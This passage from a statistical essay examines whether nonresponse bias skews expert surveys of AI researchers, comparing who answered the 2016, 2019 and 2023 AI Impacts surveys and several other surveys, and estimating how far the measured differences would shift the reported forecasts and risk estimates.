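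The comparison also covers more people than the published opinions do. It includes all 524 people who completed any part of the survey, but only 373 answered the question about HLMI's long-run effects, and 296 remained in the main forecasting analysis. Some answers were missing because of the team's technical error, which was presumably unrelated to people's opinions. If the others who didn't answer were less interested in the distant future, the 373 could be less typical than the 524.

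### Who answered a second time?

The 2019 team also wrote to the 352 people who had responded in 2016, and 84 of them (24%) replied. Unlike most nonresponders, those who did not reply have earlier forecasts on record. Zhang and colleagues compared the traits of the two groups using data collected for the 2016 survey.

| Trait | Answered again | Did not answer again | Difference (standard error) |
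|---|---|---|---|
| Studied in Asia | 14% | 29% | −16 (5)* |
| Studied in Europe | 27% | 22% | +5 (5) |
| Studied in North America | 30% | 20% | +9 (5) |
| Studied in the US | 28% | 15% | +13 (5) |
| Studied in China | 8% | 15% | −7 (4) |
| Men | 94% | 95% | −1 (3) |
| Mean citations | 2,687 | 2,729 | −41 (976) |
| Mean year of starting PhD | 2006.6 | 2007.5 | −0.95 (0.83) |

*Significant after Holm's correction.

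The gap for researchers who had studied in Asia has a standardised difference of nearly 0.4, the largest in the two surveys, although the 14% is only 12 of 84 people. It added to the smaller shortfall in 2016. Among researchers whose region is known, those who had studied in Asia made up about 38% of the people invited in 2016, 33% of those who responded, and less than 20% of those who responded both times.

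The people who answered again had started their PhDs about a year earlier than those who didn't, so they were not more junior, though the gap is well within chance. One possible reason is that students lose their university email addresses when they graduate, so the youngest responders of 2016 may have been the hardest to reach in 2019. Average citations were nearly identical, but with a standard error of 976, a gap as large as the one in 2016, about 1,800 citations, could have gone undetected.

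When Zhang and colleagues put all the traits into a regression, no single trait was significantly associated with answering again. People who had studied in Asia were still an estimated 13 percentage points less likely to answer again than the reference group, but the estimate was less precise than before the adjustment, with a standard error of 8 points.

The choice of reference group explains much of that. The regression compares Asia with the regions outside Asia, Europe and North America, which account for only about 35 of the 472 people. It also has separate terms for studying in the US and in China, which overlap with the terms for North America and Asia. Someone who studied in the US gets both the US coefficient (+0.199) and the North American one (−0.131), a total of +0.068. The estimated gap between them and someone who studied in an Asian country other than China is about 20 points.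 Comparing Asia with everywhere else would have tested the Asian gap more directly.

Together, the traits predicted who answered again (F = 1.981, p < 0.05), although the main text reports only that no single trait did. The 84 people who replied are a poor regional match for everyone who took part in 2016.

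## What did the 2023 survey find?

Women, researchers in industry, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were each about two-thirds as likely as researchers overall to respond to the 2023 survey. People in Asia also responded less often than average, though the gap was smaller. Highly cited authors were also underrepresented among responders in 2016 and 2019. The industry gap seems new, because neither earlier comparison showed one.

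All of these figures come from one paragraph in an appendix. Grace and colleagues randomly sampled 369 responders and 589 nonresponders, about 13% of all responders and 4% of all nonresponders. They looked up each person's gender, region, PhD start year, citations, and whether they worked in industry or academia. They give a single ratio for each trait, with no significance tests or intervals. The only share they report is for women, who were "around one in ten" of both groups. The teams that ran the two smaller surveys had published full tables.

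The 2023 survey paper reports no result for PhD start year, which showed the clearest difference in 2016. It describes the industry gap as the most substantial, so the gap in start year was presumably smaller, but it isn't obvious how a difference in years would be ranked against a ratio of shares.

The comparison also leaves out publication venue, which the team already knew for everyone invited. The invitation list came from the author lists of six venues, so the team could have calculated each venue's response rate exactly, without sampling or looking anyone up. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of the people who opened the survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML, but they don't report the share among all invited researchers. Venue could matter, since AI Impacts notes that AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI topics than the machine learning conferences.

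### Putting the four figures on one scale

The published figures for industry and women are ratios of shares, while those for citations and Asia are relative response rates. The formula given earlier converts ratios of shares to relative response rates. For industry, 0.61 / (0.15 × 0.61 + 0.85) = 0.65, so the industry response rate was 65% of the overall rate of 15%, or about 10%.

| Group | Published figure | Ratio of shares | Relative response rate | Response rate |
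|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% as common among responders as nonresponders | 0.61 | 0.65 | 9.8% |
| Women | 66% as common among responders as nonresponders | 0.66 | 0.70 | 10.5% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | 0.65 | 0.69 | 10.4% |
| In Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | 0.82 | 0.84 | 12.6% |
| Everyone | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.0% |

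On a common scale, the shortage of highly cited authors is as large as the shortage of women, although 69% sounds milder than 66%.

The published wording may not be right. In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues described all four figures, including those for industry and women, as relative response rates. In the October 2025 journal version, they kept the same numbers but described the industry and women's figures as ratios of shares. In its FAQ, published at the end of that month, AI Impacts still says that women took part at around 66% of the base rate.

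The journal wording is probably correct. Only two of the four descriptions changed, which looks like a deliberate correction, and the FAQ may repeat the older text. The other two figures seem to be relative response rates in every version. The survey's web page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), likewise compares authors with over 1,000 citations to "the base rate among those we contacted".

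If the preprint was right, the response rates were only slightly lower, at 9.2% instead of 9.8% for industry researchers and 9.9% instead of 10.5% for women.

The figure for Asia is ambiguous in a different way, because the FAQ applies the same 84% to people who did their undergraduate study in Asia, while the paper's "people in Asia" seems to mean where they are now. Grace and colleagues break down some 2023 participants' HLMI forecasts by undergraduate region, and 39% of those participants had studied in Asia. If the FAQ is right and the sampled responders were similar to them, about 47% of nonresponders had studied there. If the paper means current location, the shares of responders and nonresponders in Asia could both be much lower.

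### How much could be chance?

The women's figure rests on few people. If women were 11% of the sampled nonresponders and 7.3% of the sampled responders, which fits "around one in ten", there were about 65 women in the first group and 27 in the second. For a trait that a out of n₁ responders and b out of n₂ nonresponders have, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the ratio of shares is:

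**standard error = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)**

This gives 0.22 for women, and a 95% interval for the ratio of roughly 0.4 to 1.0. Women may have been anywhere from less than half as common among responders as among nonresponders to equally common. The p-value is about 0.06, just above the usual threshold for significance. The 2016 survey found a similar shortage of women among responders, but the 2019 survey found almost no shortage, so it is unclear whether women are generally less willing to answer these surveys.

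The other intervals depend on shares that Grace and colleagues do not report, so the next table uses plausible values. The 36% for industry is the share among nonresponders in 2019, the 47% for Asia is the estimate above, and the remaining values are guesses.

| Group | Assumed share of nonresponders | Ratio of shares | 95% interval | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 20% | 0.61 | 0.44 to 0.84 | −0.21 |
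| Works in industry | 36% | 0.61 | 0.49 to 0.76 | −0.31 |
| Women | 11% | 0.66 | 0.43 to 1.02 | −0.13 |
| At least 1,000 citations | 30% | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.83 | −0.24 |
| At least 1,000 citations | 45% | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.78 | −0.33 |
| In Asia | 30% | 0.82 | 0.66 to 1.02 | −0.12 |
| In Asia | 47% | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.95 | −0.17 |

The industry gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its interval would stay below 1 even if only a tenth of nonresponders worked in industry, and the real share was almost certainly higher. The citation gap is about as unlikely to be due to chance. Whether the Asian gap is significant depends on the unpublished Asian share of nonresponders, and the threshold is about a third. All these intervals are somewhat too narrow because they assume the coders found every trait for every person and made no mistakes.

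The standardised differences are all above the usual warning level of 0.1, and the larger ones are close to the largest differences in the 2016 and 2019 surveys. The citation gap is fairly consistent with those surveys. If the logarithms of citation counts followed a bell curve, the 2016 averages would imply that authors with at least 1,000 citations were about 0.80 times as common among responders as among nonresponders, and the 2019 averages would imply 0.76. The 2023 ratio of 0.65 is lower, but all three surveys are uncertain enough that the true ratio may not have changed.

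People who studied in Asia were underrepresented among respondents in all three surveys, though the shortfall was too small to be significant in 2016 or 2019. The pooled ratio, weighted by precision, is about 0.87, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 0.95. This assumes that the 2023 figure refers to undergraduate study, as the FAQ says. If so, researchers who studied in Asia are probably somewhat less likely to respond.

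### Did industry researchers become less willing to answer?

In 2019, 35% of responders and 36% of nonresponders worked in industry, a ratio of 0.97. A drop to 0.61 in four years would be large, but the two teams may have measured different things.

The 2019 coders could record both an academic and an industrial job for the same person. Grace and colleagues don't explain how they handled people with both in 2023. If they put each person in one category and counted anyone with a university post as an academic, their industry group would contain only people who worked solely outside universities. The closest equivalent in 2019 is the group without an academic post, which made up 20% of responders and 32% of nonresponders. That ratio of 0.63 is almost identical to the 0.61 found in 2023. The simplest explanation is that in both years, researchers without a university job were reluctant to answer.

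Some features of the 2023 survey could still have discouraged people in industry. The main group of researchers had nine days to respond, from 15 to 24 October, whereas the 2022 survey was open for more than seven weeks. Busy people are more likely to miss a short deadline, and they may be more common in companies and among highly cited authors. The $50 payment could also have widened the gap, since it is worth more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer. The team first tested the payment on two random groups of about 1,000 researchers, one with the offer and one without, and extended it to everyone because the response rate was substantially higher in the paid group. Comparing the employers of respondents in the two test groups would show whether the money attracted academics in particular.

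Outdated addresses may also explain part of the gap. Grace and colleagues don't say whether they removed the 1,607 people whose addresses failed, 9% of those who did not answer, before sampling the nonresponders. If they didn't, around 55 of the 589 nonresponders sampled never received the invitation, and many of them could have moved to companies. The published averages would be missing industry researchers whether those researchers refused or were never reached, but a bad address is less likely than a refusal to be related to someone's opinion of AI.

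The size of the industry group matters as much as the ratio. Grace and colleagues point out that only around one in ten were women, which limits how far their absence could shift the overall results. They are right, since women's share of responders would be only about three percentage points too low. The same argument would be much weaker for industry researchers, and Grace and colleagues don't make it. If 20% of nonresponders worked in industry, industry researchers would make up 19% of everyone invited but 12% of responders. If the share were 36%, as in 2019, they would make up 34% of those invited and 22% of responders. The shortfall would be two to four times as large as the one for women.

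### "Most groups responded at similar rates"

According to the journal paper's abstract, "most groups responded at similar rates" in evaluations of participation bias. The preprint's abstract has no such statement, although it reports the same comparison with the same four numbers. Three of the four groups with published figures responded at about 10%, compared with 15% overall.

Comparing each group's response rate with the overall rate also understates the differences, because the overall rate includes the group itself. If 20% to 36% of nonresponders worked in industry, everyone else had a response rate of 16% to 18%, and industry researchers were 55% to 60% as likely to respond as other researchers.

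The abstract can be defended if "groups" includes the majority on each trait. Men, for instance, responded at about 15.6%, very close to the average. But men made up nine-tenths of the people invited, so their rate would almost certainly be close to the average even if response depended on gender. The team may also have found similar rates among groups that the paper doesn't mention, such as Europeans and North Americans or people who started their PhDs in different decades. Without those figures, readers can't check whether "most" is accurate.

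According to the appendix, industry researchers and highly cited authors responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate. Response rates probably also differed by region, and possibly by gender. Most readers will take the sentence to mean that the chance of answering hardly depended on who people were. It would have been more accurate to state the lower rates for industry researchers and highly cited authors.

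Grace and colleagues make a more careful claim in the appendix, that there is no evidence "suggesting strong participation bias". This can be true even though response rates differ between groups, provided the groups hold similar opinions. They checked whether opinions varied with these traits among respondents. The two claims need different evidence, but the abstract includes only the one about rates.

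### The 2022 survey relied on the 2016 check

The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, because another survey was using the other half of the addresses. It received 738 responses, a response rate of 17%. Grace and colleagues do not report comparing responders with nonresponders for that year.

When someone asked online whether researchers worried about AI might have been more likely to complete it, Grace replied that this was possible but probably had a smaller effect than one might think. One reason was the vague invitation. The other was that the team had compared responders with a random subset of nonresponders in 2016 and found that they weren't very different. Grace added that most participants had been offered payment, usually $50, but doubted that this had raised the response rate much. (The randomised test in 2023 suggests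 that it probably had.)

The 2016 check is some evidence about 2022, since both surveys invited authors from the same two conferences and asked nearly the same questions. But "not very different" understates the differences in 2016, when responders were clearly more junior and less cited. The field had also grown. A response rate of 17% implies that the 2022 team contacted about 4,300 people, so the full list would have been around 8,700, more than five times the 1,634 of 2016. Most of those invited in 2022 can't have been on the earlier list, and they may have had different reasons for answering or not.

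The survey had also become better known since 2016, when invited researchers had no earlier edition to recognise. According to AI Impacts, the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. The 2022 invitation linked to the paper's Google Scholar page. That page did not mention extinction, but people who remembered the coverage could guess the topic and use that to decide whether to respond. A comparison of responders and nonresponders from 2016 can't show how many people did this.

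Two other gaps in the 2016 check matter more in hindsight. It had no employer data for nonresponders, and employer was the largest measured difference in 2023. It also didn't cover people who started the survey but didn't finish. In 2022, 559 of the 738 participants (76%) answered the question about HLMI's long-run effects, and only 73% finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. Dropouts could therefore have biased the 2022 results more than the 2023 results.

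The later check is a better guide to 2022 than the earlier one, at least for citations. Highly cited researchers were underrepresented in 2016, 2019 and 2023, so they probably were in 2022 too. The 2019 and 2023 results suggest that people without a university post were also underrepresented in 2022, though by an unknown amount.

### No published comparison for 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, a forum post from July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent surveys of AI researchers, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. The AI Impacts FAQ, published on 31 October 2025, still describes them as coming soon. As of early December 2026, AI Impacts does not appear to have published them, or any comparison of that year's responders and nonresponders. The FAQ does mention a few replies from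 people who declined in 2024, but these are about why they didn't take part, not about their citations or employers.

A second lookup of the same size would mainly help with traits that the 2023 lookup left uncertain. If women were again 0.66 times as common among responders as among nonresponders, combining the two years would narrow the interval from roughly 0.4–1.0 to 0.5–0.9, enough to rule out equal shares. For industry, the team could learn more by publishing the 2023 counts and explaining how the coders classified people with two jobs than by doing a second lookup.

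## Do other surveys of AI researchers show the same pattern?

Academics were also overrepresented in a survey of recent AI PhDs, as they were in the 2019 and 2023 surveys. A survey of language researchers seemed to have too few students rather than too many. Both teams compared their participants with figures for a wider population instead of looking up their own nonresponders. This is easier but leaves more room for error. Neither team compared citations.

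### The source of the "common" academic skew

Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote that an academic skew appears to be common in surveys of AI talent, but they cited only one survey, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Remco Zwetsloot also worked on that survey. CSET published the results in two briefs, *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) and *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020).

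The team identified nearly 3,500 people who had written AI dissertations at top-ranked US universities, mostly between 2014 and 2018, and found email addresses for 2,325 of them. Of those, 254 (11%) completed the survey. Among respondents, 54% worked in academia and 38% in the private sector. Earlier CSET research, based on the CVs of similar graduates, had found 34% in academia and 60% in the private sector. The standardised differences are about 0.41 for academia and −0.45 for the private sector, larger than any employer gap in the 2019 survey. Dual posts can't explain much of this, since only 12% of participants had a second affiliation and fewer than half of those combined academia with industry.

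If the people invited had the same mix of employers as in the CV figures, about 17% of academics and 7% of private-sector researchers answered. But the invitation list may have included a larger share of academics, because the team could only invite people whose addresses it could find, and universities often publish their researchers' addresses. The CV figures imply that about 1,190 of the 3,500 graduates were academics. If the team had found addresses for all of them, academics would have made up 51% of the people invited. This extreme case would account for nearly all of the skew. Aiken and colleagues mention both explanations, that academics may have been more willing to answer and that they may have been easier to reach by email. They could have separated the two by counting how many of the 2,325 people invited worked in each sector.

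The team found new addresses for 109 people whose first ones had failed, and 14% of them responded, slightly more than the 11% overall. Although that is only about 15 people, the result gives no sign that researchers who are hard to reach are also reluctant to answer.

The search for addresses had a larger effect on researchers in China. They made up 17% of the people whose addresses were missing or invalid, but 1% of those with usable ones. Based on the approximate totals above, about 200 of them had no usable address and about 23 had one. Around nine in ten of the graduates working in China therefore could not have taken part, and they would not appear in a comparison of responders with nonresponders.

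Aiken and colleagues nonetheless call their sample representative by current country of employment, country of undergraduate study and year of PhD, but they give no figures for these comparisons. The claim about country of employment is hard to reconcile with the missing addresses, since about 6% of the full list would have been working in China and few if any participants were. The similarity in PhD year is weak evidence about seniority, because nearly everyone on the list had finished their PhDs within a few years of one another and none were still students.

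### Language researchers and membership statistics

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their target population was everyone who had written at least two papers in the previous three years for venues linked to the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional society. They counted 6,323 such people. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to this population.

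That is 5% of the population, but it isn't a response rate in the usual sense, because the team did not invite all 6,323 people. The team advertised the survey on Twitter, through the ACL's mailing list, in Slack channels and with posters at a conference. It also sent personal invitations to 568 authors with at least eight qualifying papers since 2019. Nobody knows which of the others saw an advertisement and ignored it, so there is no clear group of nonresponders to look up.

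The team instead compared its participants with statistics that the ACL had published about its members and conference attendees:

| Trait | Participants | ACL figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 35% of members, 2021 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 8% | 26% of members, 2021 |
| China | 3% | 9% of members, 2021 |
| Students | 35% | 53% of members, 2021 |
| Gender | 67% men, 25% women | Roughly the same among attendees of a 2017 conference |

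The regional gaps are large. The shortage of researchers from Asia and the Pacific has a standardised difference of about −0.5, compared with −0.08 in both the 2016 and 2019 surveys for people who had studied in Asia. Michael and colleagues suspect that their recruitment methods caused much of the shortage, particularly their use of Twitter, where 37% of participants had heard about the survey. The shortage is therefore weak evidence about whether Asian researchers would decline a personal email.

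Such an imbalance can still change the results. About 51% of participants agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Among participants in the US, 61% agreed, which implies that about 37% of those elsewhere did. If 35% of participants had been in the US, as was true of ACL members, and the rates of agreement had stayed the same in both groups, overall agreement would have been about 46% instead of 51%.

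The apparent shortage of students, which contrasts with the junior skew in 2016 and 2019, may not be real. A student can join the ACL before publishing anything, while the survey's target population excluded anyone with fewer than two recent papers. ACL members should therefore include a larger share of students than the target population does, so students could look underrepresented even if they were as willing as professors to take part. The personal invitations to prolific authors would also have made the sample more senior. Michael and colleagues say it is unclear whether students were underrepresented among recently published authors.

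### What a comparison with published statistics can miss

The lookups in 2016, 2019 and 2023 compared people on the same invitation list, so apart from coding errors and outdated addresses, any difference came from who chose to answer. A comparison with membership statistics also reflects who heard about the survey and who counts as a member. These effects can add up or cancel out. If a society had unusually many students and students were unusually keen to answer, the participants could match the membership exactly and still include too many students.

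Published statistics also cover few traits. The ACL's figures include country and student status but not citations or employers, so Michael and colleagues had no benchmark for the share of academics among their participants (73%). That share affects the overall results on some questions, such as whether private firms have too much influence on the field, where 82% of academics agreed compared with 58% of researchers in industry.

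Michael and colleagues could have used a better benchmark for at least one trait, publication count. They had counted the 6,323 authors from an online archive of the field's papers, which also shows how many papers each author has. Comparing those totals with participants' reported publications would have shown roughly whether prolific authors were overrepresented, even without knowing who had answered. They do not report such a comparison.

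A benchmark can also have a nonresponse problem. Aiken and colleagues describe their sample, which was 74% male, as representative of the field by gender. One of the three sources they cite is *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), which recruited volunteers through AI mailing lists. In its first survey, 195 people opened the link, 103 finished, and 98 counted as AI researchers. If women were more or less likely than men to volunteer, that survey would not be a reliable measure of the field's gender balance.

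### Is AI Impacts' criticism of the largest survey fair?

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, 53% more than the 2023 survey received. The results first appeared in UCL's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) describes the methods in more detail. When participants named the one thing about AI that most worried them, only about 3% of the answers concerned existential risk. This is consistent with the 5% median from 2023, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. But people may cite the 3% as a correction to AI Impacts' results, so it matters whether the participants were typical of AI researchers.

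In its FAQ, AI Impacts criticizes the UCL survey for a 4% response rate, no reported efforts to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, an unclear choice of population, and the exclusion of 20% of completed surveys. The FAQ appeared in October 2025, before the later paper, and some of the criticisms hold up better than others when checked against that paper.

The 4% is correct if it means responses analysed, since the team emailed 99,516 people. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Neither figure is fairly comparable to AI Impacts' 15%, which includes people who answered only some questions and excludes addresses that failed. If we count only people who reached the end and divide by every address used, the response rate is about 5% for the UCL survey (5,318 people) and 13% for the 2023 survey. The 2023 survey's rate is still much higher,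 but the gap is smaller than the FAQ suggests.

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL tried to reduce nonresponse bias by sending two reminders, but they offered no payment and report no comparison with nonresponders. They say only that some self-selection is likely, because people interested in the survey's questions are "unlikely to be perfectly representative" of AI researchers.

It is now clear which population the survey drew from. The team collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related sections of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before formal publication. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team says it selected the 99,516 from them at random. Some details are still unclear, including how the team found the email addresses. O'Donovan and colleagues also call their approach "purposive, convenience sampling", which doesn't fit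 well with random selection.

The 20% figure is accurate, because 1,058 of the 5,318 completed surveys are missing from the analysis. According to the paper, the team kept only completed surveys from people who ticked a consent box. If missing consent explains the whole gap, the exclusions were ethically required and probably had little to do with opinions about AI.

The lack of a comparison is the most serious of these problems. About 77% of participants worked at universities or research organisations, but without the same figure for everyone invited, we can't tell whether academics were more likely to respond or just write most of the papers on arXiv. Participants from companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, so if they were underrepresented, the results would make researchers as a whole look somewhat more sympathetic to public concern than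 they are. The team's collection of papers already links each author to research areas and dates. If the team kept a record of who responded, it could compare respondents and nonrespondents on these traits across all 99,516 people without searching for web pages.

### Surveys with less to compare

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists in AI reliability and security which research deserved funding. They invited 515 people, most of whom had written notable papers in the area, and 53 took part, a response rate of 10.3% (they report 10.6%). They do not compare the citations, seniority or employers of responders and nonresponders.

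O'Brien and colleagues noticed an imbalance in research area. They spread invitations roughly evenly across topics, but responses remained uneven after the team contacted 45 more people in neglected areas. They suggest that the number of machine learning academics among the participants may have skewed the answers toward topics popular in that field. Responses were anonymous, so the team couldn't check who had answered. They could still have compared the employers of all 515 people with those reported by the 43 participants who gave demographic details, but with so few answers, the comparison would reliably detect only a standardised difference of about 0.45 or more.

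Other recent surveys add little evidence on this question. O'Donovan and colleagues describe three of them. Bao and colleagues received 2,352 answers from AI scientists, a response rate of 8%. Another survey covered 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts. O'Donovan and colleagues mention no comparison with nonresponders for any of the three. CSET has also surveyed 160 AI professionals about military funding, but all of them worked in industry, so the results can't show whether academics are more willing to answer.

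Even a well-measured pattern might not hold in a survey on another subject. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the views of about 525 AI researchers on questions such as whether AI could have emotions or free will. An invitation that revealed such a topic could attract different people than a vague one about the future of AI progress.

### Where the surveys agree

The three surveys that found a shortage of highly cited researchers all invited authors from leading AI conferences, so the shortage may not hold for a broader group, such as everyone who posts AI papers on arXiv. The skew toward academics also appeared among a wider range of people in CSET's survey, which drew its list from dissertations rather than conference papers, although the search for addresses may explain much of it there. All five surveys had fewer researchers with Asian backgrounds than expected, but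 the reasons clearly differ. Career stage and gender show no consistent pattern.

The table shows how participants differed from the comparison group. A dash means that the team published no comparison.

| Trait | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 | AI PhDs (Aiken and colleagues) | Language researchers (Michael and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Nonresponders | Nonresponders | Nonresponders | Other data on AI and STEM graduates | ACL members and attendees |
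| Citations | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | – | – |
| Career stage | More junior | More junior | – | Similar, within a narrow range | Fewer students, but a poor benchmark |
| Employer | – | More academics, similar share in industry | Fewer in industry | More academics, fewer in industry | – |
| Asian background | Slightly fewer, not significant | Slightly fewer, not significant | Fewer, significance uncertain | Fewer Chinese nationals | Far fewer |
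| Women | Fewer | Similar | Fewer, borderline significance | Described as similar | Similar |

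## Would the measured differences change the reported opinions?

The measured differences probably wouldn't change the reported opinions much. If every type of researcher had answered in proportion to its numbers on the invitation list, the 2023 median probability of an extremely bad outcome would almost certainly still be 5%, and the forecast dates for HLMI would move by a couple of years at most. These estimates assume that the researchers who answered think like nonresponders of the same type.

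A trait can bias an average only if it is related both to answering and to opinion. If every left-handed researcher ignored the survey, the results would hardly change, because handedness presumably has nothing to do with views on AI. A trait that divides opinion sharply is also harmless if people on both sides of the divide answer at the same rate. For a trait that splits researchers into a group and everyone else, the bias is:

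**bias = (group's share of responders − its share of everyone invited) × (group's average answer − everyone else's average answer)**

Suppose a group makes up 20% of responders but 30% of everyone invited, and its members are 10 points less likely than others to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The published share is then one point too high. The error is small even though both gaps are fairly large, because it is the product of the two. Most of the real corrections are also small.

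### Citations

In the 2016 survey, citations and seniority did not significantly predict when responders expected HLMI. Grace and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each responder's median number of years until HLMI on citations, seniority, gender, region and question wording. Responders with citations one standard deviation higher expected HLMI about 10% sooner, and those with seniority one standard deviation higher expected it about 10% later. Both p-values were around 0.45.

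The seniority estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 15% sooner to 42% later. But responders were only about 0.22 standard deviations more junior than everyone invited, so even the top of that interval implies a correction of about 8%, or less than four years on a 45-year forecast. The central estimates for citations and seniority each imply a correction of about 2%, in opposite directions. This supports the team's claim that it could rule out large bias from these two traits, at least for HLMI dates.

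The 2023 team also found no significant relationship between citations and HLMI dates, but its breakdown by citation count covers only 229 of the 1,714 people who gave forecasts. With about 57 people in each quarter of the sample, a comparison of the top and bottom quarters would reliably detect only gaps of about half a standard deviation or more.

For the risk question, Grace and colleagues report how many 2023 responders at each level of seniority gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance:

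| Group | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

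Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate. If we assume that they made up 30% of the invitation list, we can work out the correction by hand:

1. Their share of responders was 0.69 × 30% = 20.7%.
2. All responders together gave 57.8%, so the less cited responders must have given (57.8 − 0.207 × 59.0) / 0.793 = 57.5%.
3. With the highly cited group restored to 30%, the overall share is 0.30 × 59.0 + 0.70 × 57.5 = 57.9%.

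The correction raises the published figure by 0.14 points. If highly cited authors made up 45% of the list instead of 30%, the correction would still be only about a quarter of a point.

Sampling error in the 59.0% matters more. The team seems to have known citation counts only for the responders it looked up, at most 369 people, of whom about 76 would have had 1,000 citations. The true figure for highly cited responders could then be between about 48% and 70%, which would put the corrected share between 56.6% and 59.2%.

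### Did seniority have "little effect"?

Grace and colleagues conclude from the same table that seniority had "little effect" on the probability of an extremely bad outcome. The rows for citations and PhD start year mostly support this, but the rows for years in the field do not. The share of responders who gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance falls from 57.8% overall to 48.0% among people with 20 or more years in their field. This group's median was therefore below 5%, unlike the overall median.

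As with the response rates, comparing a group with the overall figure understates how much the group differs from everyone else. The median participant had worked in their area of AI for about five years. If half of the participants had at least five years' experience, about 61% of those with less must have given 5% or more, which is 13 percentage points higher than among people with 20 years' experience.

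Some of this could be chance. The table doesn't show how many people are in each row, but if 100 people had 20 or more years in the field, the margin of error on their 48.0% would be about 10 points either way. The steady decline across the three rows is also weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone in the 20-year group is counted in the other two.

It is unclear why years in the field would matter more than years since starting a PhD. People who have spent 20 years in one field may have seen more predictions about AI fail, or they may work in older areas of AI where rapid progress seems less likely. The difference could also come from who supplied each kind of data.

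Citations made little difference to how worried researchers were, but the most experienced researchers may have been noticeably less worried. Responders were more junior than nonresponders in 2016 and 2019. If less experienced researchers were also more worried in those years, the surveys overstated concern, as critics suspect. The effect would be small, because researchers with 20 years in the field are probably a small minority. Even if everyone invited had answered like this group, 48% would have given at least 5%, and the median would be only slightly below 5%.

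### Employer, and what medians can hide

In 2023, industry and academic researchers both gave median probabilities of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome, 15% to an "on balance bad" one and 20% to a "neutral" one. Industry researchers gave somewhat higher probabilities to good outcomes, with medians of 12.75% for "extremely good" and 30% for "on balance good", compared with 10% and 25% among academics. Both groups had a median of 5% on the separate questions about human extinction.

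Equal medians are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because people tend to answer in round numbers. About a fifth of the 2023 responders put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more but below 10%, and most of them probably answered exactly 5%. A group can be much more or less worried than average and still have a median of 5%.

An invented example shows how much this can hide:

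| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 31% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 31% | 49% |
| **Median** | **5%** | **5%** |
| **Mean** | **7.7%** | **11.1%** |

The share giving at least 5% is 51% in group A and 69% in group B. If a survey had too few people from group A, its published mean and shares would be too high, although a table of medians would show no difference between the groups.

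However, the medians set some limits. A median of 5% means that at least half of industry responders gave 5% or more. If exactly half did, and industry researchers were 22% of responders, then 60% of the others must have given 5% or more to produce the overall figure of 57.8%. Raising the industry share to 34%, the higher of the earlier estimates of their share of everyone invited, would lower the overall figure to 56.6%. If industry researchers were the more worried group, raising their share would increase the overall figure instead.

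The 2019 survey allows a similar check for forecast dates. In the regression by Zhang and colleagues, academics expected human-level machine intelligence about 9% later than others, with a 95% interval from 22% sooner to 53% later. Academics were 80% of responders and about 70% of everyone invited. Even if the true difference were 53%, correcting the imbalance would make the forecast only about 4% sooner, or less than two years.

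### Gender and publication venue

Women in the 2023 survey generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Since they were underrepresented, the published probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are probably slightly too high. Grace and colleagues don't report the size of the difference, but women's share of responders was only about three percentage points too low. Even if women were 30 points less likely than men to assign at least a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome, correcting for their underrepresentation would lower the overall share of responders who did so by less than a point.

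Gender did not significantly predict HLMI dates in 2016, but the survey had too few women for a precise estimate. Women expected HLMI an estimated 22% sooner than men, with an interval from 64% sooner to 68% later.

Publication venue probably matters even less for forecast dates. The 2023 team compared participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the four newly added venues. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by about three months. Their dates for the full automation of all jobs, which participants expected to be 93 years away, differed by about six years. So although the team didn't publish response rates by venue, unequal rates would hardly have changed the HLMI forecast.

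### Region

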